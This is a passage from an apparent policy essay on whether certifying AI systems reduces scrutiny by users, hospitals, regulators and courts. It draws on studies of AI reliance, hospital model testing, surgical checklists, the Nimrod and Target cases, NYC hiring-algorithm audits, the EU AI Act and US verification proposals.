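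This is stronger evidence than the trust ratings because the participants did the kind of work they do for a living, and Dell'Acqua recorded how they did it. It also shows that the harmful case in the break-even formula can happen in practice, since the people using the better tool lost more accuracy than the tool had gained. But the experiment tested the effect of believed quality, not of certification. A recruiter who knows an AI's accuracy knows how well it does the task at hand, whereas a certificate may not mention accuracy, may concern the firm rather than the product, and may never reach the person doing the checking. A certificate therefore probably affects effort less, unless people read it as a promise of general quality, as many seem to do.

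People also rely too much on AI systems that have no certificate. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) describes an experiment in which people read transcripts from a game show and tried to tell truth from lies with help from an AI adviser. When the adviser was poor and people weren't told, they did worse than they would have alone, partly because they expected AI to be good at the task. Their performance recovered once they learnt how effective the adviser was. With a good adviser, they did better whether or not they knew its quality.

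This matters for the comparison between certified and uncertified systems. Under the substitution hypothesis, users start out careful and a certificate makes them less so. If people already assume that an AI works, there may be little scrutiny for a certificate to reduce, and an honest statement of the error rate might increase scrutiny.

*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments from 2020 to 2026, found that people underused AI that would have helped them and also relied too heavily on AI that was deficient. A certificate would serve its purpose if it encouraged people to use a good system they would otherwise underuse.

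*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separates the choice of an AI system from the decision to rely on it. Participants did three tasks, including spotting deceptive hotel reviews, for ten rounds each. In every round they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score, which represented how well it would handle new cases. Some participants saw neither score, some saw only accuracy, and one group, facing a market full of poor systems, saw both.

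Seeing the accuracy scores, which gave partial information about quality, helped people avoid poor systems enough to offset a doubling of the share of poor systems on the market. It did not change how often people delegated decisions. Defenders of certification as a first filter would hope for both results.

People who saw no scores delegated too little when most systems were good and too much when most were bad, and they learnt slowly from experience. Even those who saw both scores delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and so earned about a fifth less than they could have.

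The findings of Erlei and colleagues and of Dell'Acqua are compatible because they concern different decisions. A participant who delegated a hotel review gave up the decision and had nothing left to check, while a recruiter kept the decision and could choose how hard to work on it. Hospital purchasing staff, who choose among products, are more like the participant, and the doctors who sign the letters are more like the recruiter. Good information about quality could therefore improve what the hospital buys and still make its doctors less attentive.

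### Whether hospitals test the models they buy

Unlike the participants in these experiments, organisations can run their own tests. American hospitals are the best-documented case. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) found that about 65% of the roughly 2,400 hospitals in a 2023 national survey used predictive models, which estimate such things as a patient's risk of deteriorating or of missing an appointment. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had tested models for accuracy on data from their own hospital or health system, but only 44% had tested them locally for bias, such as lower accuracy for some groups of patients.

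Newer figures are higher. In the 2024 round of the survey, 71% of hospitals used predictive models, according to a brief from the US health department's technology office. About four in five of those hospitals had evaluated the models for accuracy, and about three quarters had evaluated them for bias. The hospitals reported this themselves, and an evaluation could be anything from a careful study to a brief look at some summary figures. Still, the results do not support the idea that hospitals generally stop checking a model once they have bought it.

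Nong and colleagues found that 79% of hospitals using predictive models got them from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had built models of their own, had high operating margins, or belonged to a larger health system.

This pattern fits substitution, since hospitals that rely on a supplier may assume that the supplier has done the testing. It fits a lack of staff and money at least as well, because a hospital that can build a model has people who can test one, and a hospital with healthy finances can pay them. If that lack is the main obstacle, removing the supplier's certificate would not lead poor hospitals to run more local tests. They would use the same model with less information, or go without it.

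Local tests can produce very different results from those the developer reported. In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues published a test of a sepsis warning model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model came from Epic, a large supplier of health records software, and hundreds of hospitals were already using it. A common measure of such models is the chance that they give a higher risk score to a patient who has the condition than to one who does not, so guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported figures between 0.76 and 0.83, but at Michigan the model scored 0.63 and missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

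The Epic case shows how far performance can fall between the place where a system is tested and the place where doctors rely on it. It does not show that certificates fail, because Epic's figures were the supplier's own results and not an independent certificate. But an independent test on the original patients would not have revealed the gap either. Hospitals could find it directly only by testing accuracy locally, and 39% reported no such test in 2023.

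The survey cannot show whether hospitals treat an official clearance or a private certificate as a substitute for such a test. To find out, researchers would need to know whether each model had passed an outside examination and whether the hospital then tested it itself. Hospitals may well test cleared models less, but they may also test them more if they use them for the most serious decisions.

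### Certificates on procurement forms

Even less is known about the purchasing stage, where a deployer is most likely to see a certificate. Hospitals, banks and public bodies often send suppliers questionnaires about security, privacy and, increasingly, AI. A certificate saves both sides work because the supplier can attach it instead of answering the questions. The questionnaire was a weak form of scrutiny because suppliers were assessing themselves, so a hospital loses little by accepting a certificate in its place. But if the hospital also stops testing the system on its own records, it loses its only evidence of how the system performs on its own patients.

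The two decisions are easy to confuse because the same form often covers both. A purchasing department with 30 products to approve also has a reason to accept "independently certified" as a complete answer to the safety section.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that certification may change nothing if buyers do not care enough about safety. They argue that labels mattered in other industries because of the market and policy conditions around them. An insurer's requirement is one such condition, and its effect depends on what the insurer asks for. If it asks only for a certificate, the hospital has a reason to stop testing the system once it has one, but the hospital cannot use the certificate to avoid a yearly local test if the insurer requires both.

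### A study that would follow deployers

Almost no studies measure what deployers do before and after an AI system passes. Comparing hospitals with certified and uncertified products would not be enough to isolate the effect of certification, because careful hospitals probably prefer certified products. Following the same hospitals over time is better, but suppliers tend to improve a product just before an audit, so doctors may check it less because it has improved rather than because it passed.

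A supplier could solve both problems by randomising when hospitals learn that a system has been certified. Suppose a discharge-letter assistant earns a certificate, and the supplier tells a random half of its hospitals straight away and the other half six months later. All of them use the same version, so a difference in checking between the two groups would come from knowing about the certificate. Researchers would record how much each hospital checks, starting six months before the first announcement, to get a baseline.

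To measure the doctors' catch rate, researchers could add letters with known errors to the queue and have a pharmacist hold back any that a doctor signed. If the letters were independent, about 385 planted letters in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 60% to 50%. But doctors at the same hospital tend to behave alike, so the number of hospitals matters more than the number of letters. With 50 planted letters per hospital and modest similarity within hospitals (an intraclass correlation of 0.05), the study would need about 27 hospitals in each group. It would need about ten in each to detect a drop to 43%, the point at which the extra missed errors would cancel out a 30% cut in failures from certification.

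For the hospitals' own decisions, the researchers would need different records.

| What to record | What a difference after the announcement would mean |
| --- | --- |
| Hours spent testing the assistant on local records | A fall means that the hospital is doing less of its own testing |
| Whether the hospital retests after each update | A fall means that it is applying the certificate to versions nobody examined |
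| Faults reported to the supplier, divided by faults planted or found later | A fall means weaker detection; a raw count could fall because the assistant is better |
| Hours spent testing other AI systems | A rise of the same size means that effort has moved and not disappeared |

Most existing studies lack the last of these. The researchers would also have to judge whether the other systems were riskier.

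The design has limits. Certificates are public, so some hospitals in the second group would hear the news early, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Doctors who know about the planted letters may read more carefully in both groups. Six months may be too short for a hospital to reassign staff or cut a testing budget. The study would also estimate only the effect of the news. To learn whether certification made the assistant safer, researchers would have to test the versions from before and after the audit on the same letters. They could then put any improvement and the two catch rates into the break-even formula.

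A cheaper start would be to add a question to the national hospital survey. It would ask whether each major model has an outside certificate or clearance, and when the hospital last tested the model on its own patients. Repeating the question every year would show whether the same hospital runs local tests less often after a model passes.

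## When completing a compliance checklist replaces looking for faults

Organisations complete compliance checklists to show that they meet a rule or standard. The checklists are supposed to make people look for faults, but people can often complete them without looking. Similarly, a hospital can truthfully say in a survey that it has tested an AI model after only glancing at some figures.

### How finishing the list becomes the goal

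Suppose a standard requires the hospital using the discharge-letter assistant to ensure that doctors catch the assistant's mistakes. That work is never finished, so nobody can tick it off. The compliance team therefore turns the requirement into items with definite answers, such as "Does a doctor review every letter?" To support the answer, the team writes a review policy and keeps a log of electronic signatures. An auditor reads the policy, samples 25 letters, finds a signature on each and passes the hospital. Managers then give every ward a target of signing all its letters within a day, and judge staff on whether they meet it.

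Each of these steps is reasonable, because an auditor cannot watch doctors read, and without a target some letters might sit unsigned for days. But a doctor now helps the ward meet its target by signing 30 letters unread, and makes the ward late by reading carefully and sending two back for correction.

The log also becomes less informative. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) cites research going back to the 1970s finding that measurements become less reliable the more people use them to make decisions. Before the target, a low signing rate might have been a sign of an overworked ward, but afterwards every ward reports nearly 100%, including any where nobody reads the letters.

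SOC 2 examinations of data protection can also become checklist exercises. The firm writes its own controls to meet general criteria, and an accountant tests samples of its records. One control might require a manager to review the list of people who can open patient files every quarter. The accountant can easily confirm that four signed reviews exist, but not that the manager looked for people who should no longer have access. SOC 2 reports do list the exceptions the accountant found, so customers learn more by reading the report than by only asking whether the firm has one.

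### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

Researchers have measured the effects of checklists best in surgery, where hospitals record deaths whether or not anyone completes a checklist. The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The team checks, for example, that they have the right patient, that any antibiotics were given on time and that no sponge is missing.

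*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The researchers recorded patients' outcomes in one to four operating rooms at each hospital, told a local investigator where care was falling short, introduced the checklist and then recorded outcomes again. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied the adoption of checklists across a whole province. From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. The study compared three months of operations before each hospital introduced its checklist with three months afterwards.

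| | Eight pilot hospitals | Ontario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients or procedures before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
| Source of complication data | Patients' charts and clinical staff | Administrative records |
| Evidence that teams followed the list | Patients who received all six measured safety steps rose from 34% to 57% | Hospitals reported using a checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010 |

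The Ontario results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, but not with the near-halving in the pilot hospitals.

One explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the items without doing the checks. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* raises this doubt in its title. In the pilot, more than two in five patients did not receive all six basic steps, even with a local leader and a full-time data collector, so near-perfect use across a province is hard to believe. But the two figures measure different things, because a team can go through a checklist and still skip a step. Urbach and colleagues also describe a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the list in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. The odds of death fell by 77% for those patients and did not fall for the rest. Much of that difference is probably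 because teams are more likely to skip items in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die.

Besides the checklist, the pilot hospitals got feedback on their own failings, support from management and a visit from the lead researchers. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but the province did not require formal team training. According to Urbach and colleagues, the other studies that found large benefits combined a checklist with extensive training or used a much longer set of lists.

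The pilot's estimate of the benefit may also have been too high. The pilot had no comparison group, and its result rests on about 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after. In the four hospitals in rich countries, which were more like Ontario's, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. Staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them. Haynes and colleagues found that the results held whether or not an observer was in the room, but staff knew about the study either way.

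The Ontario study could also have missed a modest benefit, especially in complications, which administrative records capture poorly. Doctors who had worked on the WHO study disputed the Ontario study's methods and conclusions in a rebuttal published by Longwoods, though they had an interest in defending the checklist.

Scotland had better results. The review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a study of all the country's acute hospitals in which the checklist was associated with a 37% relative fall in deaths among surgical patients. Deaths among other patients showed no such trend, so a general improvement in hospital care is a less likely cause. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme, so the checklist may explain only part of the fall.

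The most plausible explanation is that the pilot overstated the benefit and that some Ontario teams completed their checklists without properly doing the checks. Nobody observed how the Ontario teams used their lists, so how much each factor mattered is unknown.

### The Nimrod safety case

An official inquiry gives clearer evidence of paperwork replacing the search for faults. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) reports that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team, and that the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

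The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Yet it "missed the key dangers". In passages quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the task became largely box-ticking.

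The engineers were therefore complacent before they began the safety case. They did not expect to find many faults, and they could complete it without finding many. Thirty years of flying was evidence of safety, but, as the rule of three implies, a good record can rule out only fairly frequent failures. The safety case was supposed to find the rarer ones. Once it was complete, an officer who worried about fire would have had a four-year study as reassurance.

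### Target's payment-card certificate

Companies that handle card payments have to meet the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, which includes requirements for firewalls, access to card data and network monitoring. The American retailer Target obtained a certificate of compliance in September 2013. Attackers got into its network that November with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor, and by mid-December they had taken the details of about 40 million payment cards.

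Target's security software had raised warnings. The company later said its staff had looked at some of the flagged activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up. An assessor can fairly easily confirm that a company has monitoring software and a procedure for handling alerts, but predicting how staff will judge a strange alert on a busy day is much harder.

This case is weaker evidence than the Nimrod, because there is no public evidence that the certificate made Target's staff less suspicious. They may instead have had too many alerts. Card-industry officials have also argued that breached companies turned out not to be compliant at the time of the breach. That may be true, since a company can pass in September and let its controls slip by November. But if investigators treat whatever lapse let the attackers in as proof of non-compliance, no breach can count against the standard,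 and customers learn little from the certificate about the months after the assessment.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm audits

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions in the city have had to commission an independent audit every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including human judgement.

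The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and combinations of the two. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for selection rates of 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing each rate by the highest one gives an "impact ratio" of 1 for men and 0.8 for women. For tools that give scores, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing it.

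The audit does not have to cover age or disability, or test whether the tool picks people who can do the job. The law also leaves much of the method to the auditor, including what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, collected the 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit with little or no data about its own hiring. The law also allows artificial test data when real data are scarce. In some audits, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores differ between groups only by chance, so the impact ratios tend to be close to 1 however biased the real tool is.

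In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. If the tool in the example above had also rejected 50 women whose sex nobody had recorded, the selection rate for women would be 40 in 150 and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. Gerchick and colleagues calculated this worst case for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, and the share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others. One auditor nevertheless stated that tools had "passed" its standards in audits that lacked this information for the vast majority of applicants.

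Wright and colleagues checked how many employers published audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered, and outsiders cannot check, so a missing report does not prove that an employer broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

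Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Employers may have held back worse results, since a low ratio could help someone suing for discrimination. Some auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. This is compatible with the earlier finding because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios and the second study covered a larger, later set of audits.

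The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the department had reviewed 32 posted audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the department had received just two complaints in two years, and that the comptroller made only 12 test calls to the city's helpline. Three quarters of those calls never reached the department. With so few audits posted and such a poor route for complaints, the low number of complaints is almost no evidence of how fair the tools are.

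The department did not use its own enforcement workbook. Its reviewers might have found more of the 17 problems if they had followed a checklist properly. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and watching demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement from the department in general, though this may not extend to these audits.

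The law has also had some effects that the complement hypothesis predicts. Outsiders discovered the random scores and the missing data because employers had to publish something. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. But neither study measured whether employers examined their tools less carefully once they had an audit to post.

### What checklists do well

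Checklists are good at catching errors that everyone already recognises as errors. Surgeons know that leaving a sponge inside a patient is harmful, but a tired team can lose count. A checklist makes the team count every time and takes very little effort.

Even Ontario's disappointing result is compatible with a worthwhile benefit. If the fall in deaths from 0.71% to 0.65% was real and the checklist caused it, the checklist prevented about one death in every 1,700 operations. If it takes three minutes to complete, that is about 85 hours of operating-room time for each life saved, which most hospitals would consider time well spent. The study could not establish that the fall was real, but it also gave no good reason to abandon the checklist.

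A stronger example comes from Michigan's intensive care units, where the physician Peter Pronovost led a programme to prevent infections from catheters that doctors insert into large veins. Staff used a checklist of simple precautions, such as washing their hands and cleaning the patient's skin with disinfectant. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes a fall in the mean infection rate from 7.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months.

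Nurses in the programme could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency, so a missed item had an immediate consequence and wasn't just recorded. But the programme also measured infections and reported the rates to staff, and it had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from letting nurses intervene.

### Lists that work and lists that people file

| List | When people complete it | What happens if an item fails | What people then track |
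| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catheter list in Michigan | During the procedure | A nurse can stop the doctor | Infections |
| Surgical checklist in the pilot | At three points in each operation | The team can fix the problem before continuing | Deaths and complications |
| Surgical checklist in Ontario | At similar points | The team can fix the problem before continuing | The share of operations with a checklist |
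| Local Law 144 audit | Once a year | This law requires no change to the tool | Impact ratios, if the employer posts them |

The more successful checklists let people act on a fault while they could still prevent harm. Surgical teams in Ontario had the same opportunity, but it was not enough. The clearest difference between Ontario and the pilot in the table is what people tracked afterwards, although the pilot hospitals also had more support. A hospital that has to publish how often it uses a checklist can reach 100% without making anyone safer. Ticking boxes does not reduce infections, though a hospital could under-report them, which is a reason to have someone else count.

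Who writes the list and how long it is also matter. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* gives the principles proposed after the Nimrod inquiry, including that safety cases should be succinct, proportionate and "home-grown". People who maintain an aircraft are more likely than a distant contractor to know where fuel leaks, and they are more likely to read a short document than a long one. Harvard School of Public Health's *Hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications* similarly advises keeping medical checklists short and very simple, and testing them carefully in real use.

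Checking only for known errors does not reveal new ones, which is a serious limitation for AI systems whose faults change with each update. The WHO checklist partly addresses this with open questions. Before the first incision, the surgeon has to describe any critical or unexpected steps to the team, rather than answer yes or no. The hospital could replace "Does a doctor review every letter?" with "What was the worst error a doctor found this month, and what did you do about it?"

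The answers would also help show whether doctors are reading the letters. Suppose a ward signs 2,000 letters a month, 0.3% of them are wrong and doctors catch 60% of the errors. The ward should log an average of 3.6 corrections a month. The chance of logging none would be about 3% in one month and less than 0.1% in two months running. If a ward reports 100% of letters signed and no corrections for two months, either its assistant is much better than expected or its doctors are not reading the letters, or not recording the errors they find. The hospital can find out which by planting a few letters with known errors.

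## What a pass does to regulators and courts

Inspectors can use a log of corrections to check whether a hospital's doctors read the letters they sign, but only if they visit the hospital. No inspectorate can visit every hospital, and an easy way to choose which to skip is to skip the certified ones. Officials may do this without any law requiring it. Legislators can go further and give a pass a fixed legal effect, for example by making it a defence against lawsuits. If a certificate turns out to be unreliable, an inspectorate can start visiting certified hospitals again the next week, but judges have to apply the defence until the legislature changes it.

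### Fewer inspections for those who pass

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals to 33% below 1988 levels by 1992 and 50% below by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined this voluntary scheme, the 33/50 programme. In *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, Innes and Sam (2008) used company records to compare firms that joined with eligible firms that did not, and tried to account for firms choosing whether to join. Regulators inspected participants less often after they joined, and participants' pollution fell.

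In the study, regulators treated a good sign about a firm as a reason to scrutinize other firms instead, as the substitution hypothesis predicts. The sign was weaker evidence than a certificate because companies joined by making a promise, without a prior factory inspection.

Researchers disagree about whether the participants deserved lighter treatment. *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2007) concluded that the fall in pollution largely continued an earlier trend. *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?* (Gamper-Rabindran, 2006) found no general reduction after excluding two ozone-depleting chemicals that companies had to phase out anyway.

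*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) offers better support for inspection relief. It examined firms that reported their own violations to the EPA and promised to police themselves. Regulators shifted enforcement away from these firms too, but their compliance and environmental performance did improve. A firm that reports its own violation has shown that it can find one, which neither a pledge nor a clean certificate shows.

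The Voluntary Protection Programs of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) are closer to certification. Since 1982, employers have been able to apply for OSHA staff to visit a worksite, interview workers and check its injury records. OSHA takes approved sites off its list for routine inspections. It still investigates complaints, deaths and serious accidents at these sites, and it re-evaluates the top-rated ones every three to five years.

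OSHA has reported that injury rates at approved sites average about half the rates for their industries. Sites generally need low rates to be approved, so this does not show that the programme makes anyone safer. But an agency deciding where to send inspectors only needs to know that approved sites are safer, whatever the reason.

Approval became a less reliable guide to safety as the programme grew. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) that the number of approved sites had more than doubled in five years, to about 2,200. About 12% had injury rates above their industry's average. The auditors also reviewed OSHA's files on 30 approved sites where workers had died. Inspectors had investigated the deaths, but the auditors found no record that the programme's staff had used the findings to reconsider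 whether those sites still qualified.

Studies of ISO 14001, the main standard for environmental management systems, are especially relevant to AI because the AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, has the same general structure. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones complied better with the Clean Air Act. *Environmental Management Systems and Company Performance* (Dahlström, Howes and colleagues, 2003) examined whether certified British sites deserved lighter regulation. It found that these sites had better procedures, but found no good evidence that they had fewer incidents, complaints or breaches.

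The two results concern different countries and measures, so both may be right. Together they suggest that a management-system certificate predicts good paperwork fairly well but good results only sometimes. An AI inspectorate that skipped firms because they held ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would be relying on the less certain prediction, that certified firms get good results.

### When inspection relief finds more faults

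Suppose an inspectorate can visit 100 of 400 hospitals a year. Half of the 400 use a certified AI assistant, and an inspector always finds a serious fault if there is one.

| Hospitals with a serious fault | Faults found if inspectors divide visits evenly | Faults found if they visit only uncertified hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% of certified, 12% of uncertified | 8 | 12 |
| 8% of both | 8 | 8 |
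| 12% of certified, 8% of uncertified | 10 | 8 |

If a pass predicts lower risk, inspectors who skip certified hospitals find 50% more faults for the same money. This is the version of the complement hypothesis in which effort moves to riskier systems. If a pass predicts nothing about risk, inspectors find as many faults as before, but those at certified hospitals persist. The result in the last row could arise if certified hospitals had cut their own checks, and inspecting them less would then add to the problem.

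An inspectorate that never visits certified hospitals cannot find out which row it is in. It could set aside ten of its 100 visits for certified hospitals chosen at random. In the first row, this would reduce the number of faults it finds by less than one a year. Ten visits provide little evidence, because even if 12% of certified hospitals had a serious fault, inspectors would have a 28% chance of finding none. But if inspectors found only two faults in 50 such visits, the inspectorate could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 12%.

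Random visits also give certified hospitals a reason to stay careful. Winston Harrington's *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) models a regulator that inspects firms with good records rarely and firms with bad records often. In the model, firms with good records obey rules that the fine alone would not make them obey, because a violation would also bring years of closer inspection. The regulator gains this influence without raising fines, but only if firms with good records can still get caught.

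With AI products, regulators have another reason to keep visiting. If 200 hospitals use the same certified assistant, one fault may affect all of them, so a visit to one could uncover a problem at the other 199. A regulator that relies on someone else's examinations will also find it hard to stop if it has lost the staff to do its own. Investigators made this criticism of American aviation regulators after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

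### The presumption of conformity in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives some passes a fixed legal effect. Before selling a system that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, the developer must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. A developer that follows certain recognised standards gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities must treat the system as meeting the law until they can show otherwise.

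The presumption applies only to requirements that the standard covers. If a standard dealt with accuracy but not with human oversight, following it would not help the developer in a dispute about oversight. The European Commission also has to list a standard for this purpose, so a company cannot get the presumption simply by holding an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

For most of the high-risk uses listed in the EU's AI Act, including recruitment and credit scoring, developers assess their own systems without an outside examiner. An outside body must take part in assessing some biometric systems, as well as many products that already needed outside assessment under other laws, such as certain medical devices. A recruiter who buys a high-risk system may therefore assume that the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, came from an independent examiner rather than the developer.

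Where an outside body does issue a certificate, it lasts at most four years for the listed uses and five for AI in regulated products, and renewal requires a new assessment. A developer also needs a new assessment if it substantially modifies the system. Changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, even if the system keeps learning in use. This exception spares developers a new assessment for every expected change, but the first examiner has to judge those changes before they happen.

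The Act also requires scrutiny after a system passes. Developers must collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life, and must generally report serious incidents within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died. Deployers must monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The complement hypothesis depends on duties and records like these.

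If a national authority finds that a system complies with the Act but still puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it can also order the developer or deployer to remove the risk by a deadline. The authority does not have to prove that the original assessment was wrong. A pass therefore affects who has to prove a breach of the rules, but it does not prevent this kind of order.

Nobody knows yet how authorities will use these powers, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. The duties for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The delay gives standards bodies time to finish the standards that the presumption depends on.

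In private lawsuits under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, courts presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it broke mandatory safety rules. The directive does not presume that a compliant product is free of defects, so an injured person can still argue that a system with a valid certificate was defective. A court can also order the company to disclose evidence.

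### Four American designs

American proposals mostly rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the state approves to check whether AI systems achieve stated safety outcomes. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from licensed private regulators, and to a version that Dean Ball calls "private governance". Supporters argue that legislators know less about AI than the companies do and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They say private verifiers could keep up with the technology and would compete to set better standards.

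| Design | Who would undergo examination | Legal benefit to the developer | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 813 | Developers who volunteer | A shield from tort liability | Failed in 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | The largest frontier developers, by law | None | In committee in September 2026 |
| Connecticut's pilot | Developers who volunteer | Evidence they can use in some private lawsuits | Starts on 1 October 2027 |
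| Federal testing before release | Developers who volunteer | No shield from private lawsuits | Began under an executive order of 2 June 2026 |

SB 813 offered the largest reward. As AI Frontiers describes the bill, a developer could have earned protection from tort claims, which are lawsuits by injured people seeking damages, by meeting the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. Legal protection for those who meet stated conditions is called a safe harbour. The organisation's judgement would have determined whether some injured people could recover anything, as well as whether the system was safe enough to recommend.

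The executive order offers the weakest legal protection of the four. Developers can volunteer frontier models for federal testing before release, but a president cannot change state negligence law by executive order, so a favourable result does not stop anyone from suing. Still, officials who have tested a model may feel less need to investigate it later, and customers may mistake the test for government approval. The White House had not published the framework for these reviews by early September, so outsiders could not check what a developer gained from a good result or what officials would do after a bad one.

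### The FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make verification compulsory, so developers would not need a legal reward to take part. Six representatives from both parties introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to hire a licensed IVO.

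Once a year, an outside auditor would check whether each of these developers had followed its own published safety framework. The IVO would judge whether the framework and the developer's actual practices are good enough. Like the outside assessment under the White House accord, the audit would measure a developer only against its own standards, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass the audit and still fail the IVO's assessment.

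The bill defines "good enough" as risk mitigation that makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or an attack with a biological weapon. A very useful model could therefore pass while carrying a considerable risk, so a pass would not mean "no serious danger". The assessment would also not cover ordinary harms, such as wrong doses in discharge letters.

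The IVO would have to report at least every six months on what it examined, how it did so, and any limits on its access. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have less chance to soften the findings before the government sees them. If the IVO concluded that new information or a change to a model had invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it would have seven days to file a new report. The government could also order an extra assessment at any time, such as after a serious incident. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

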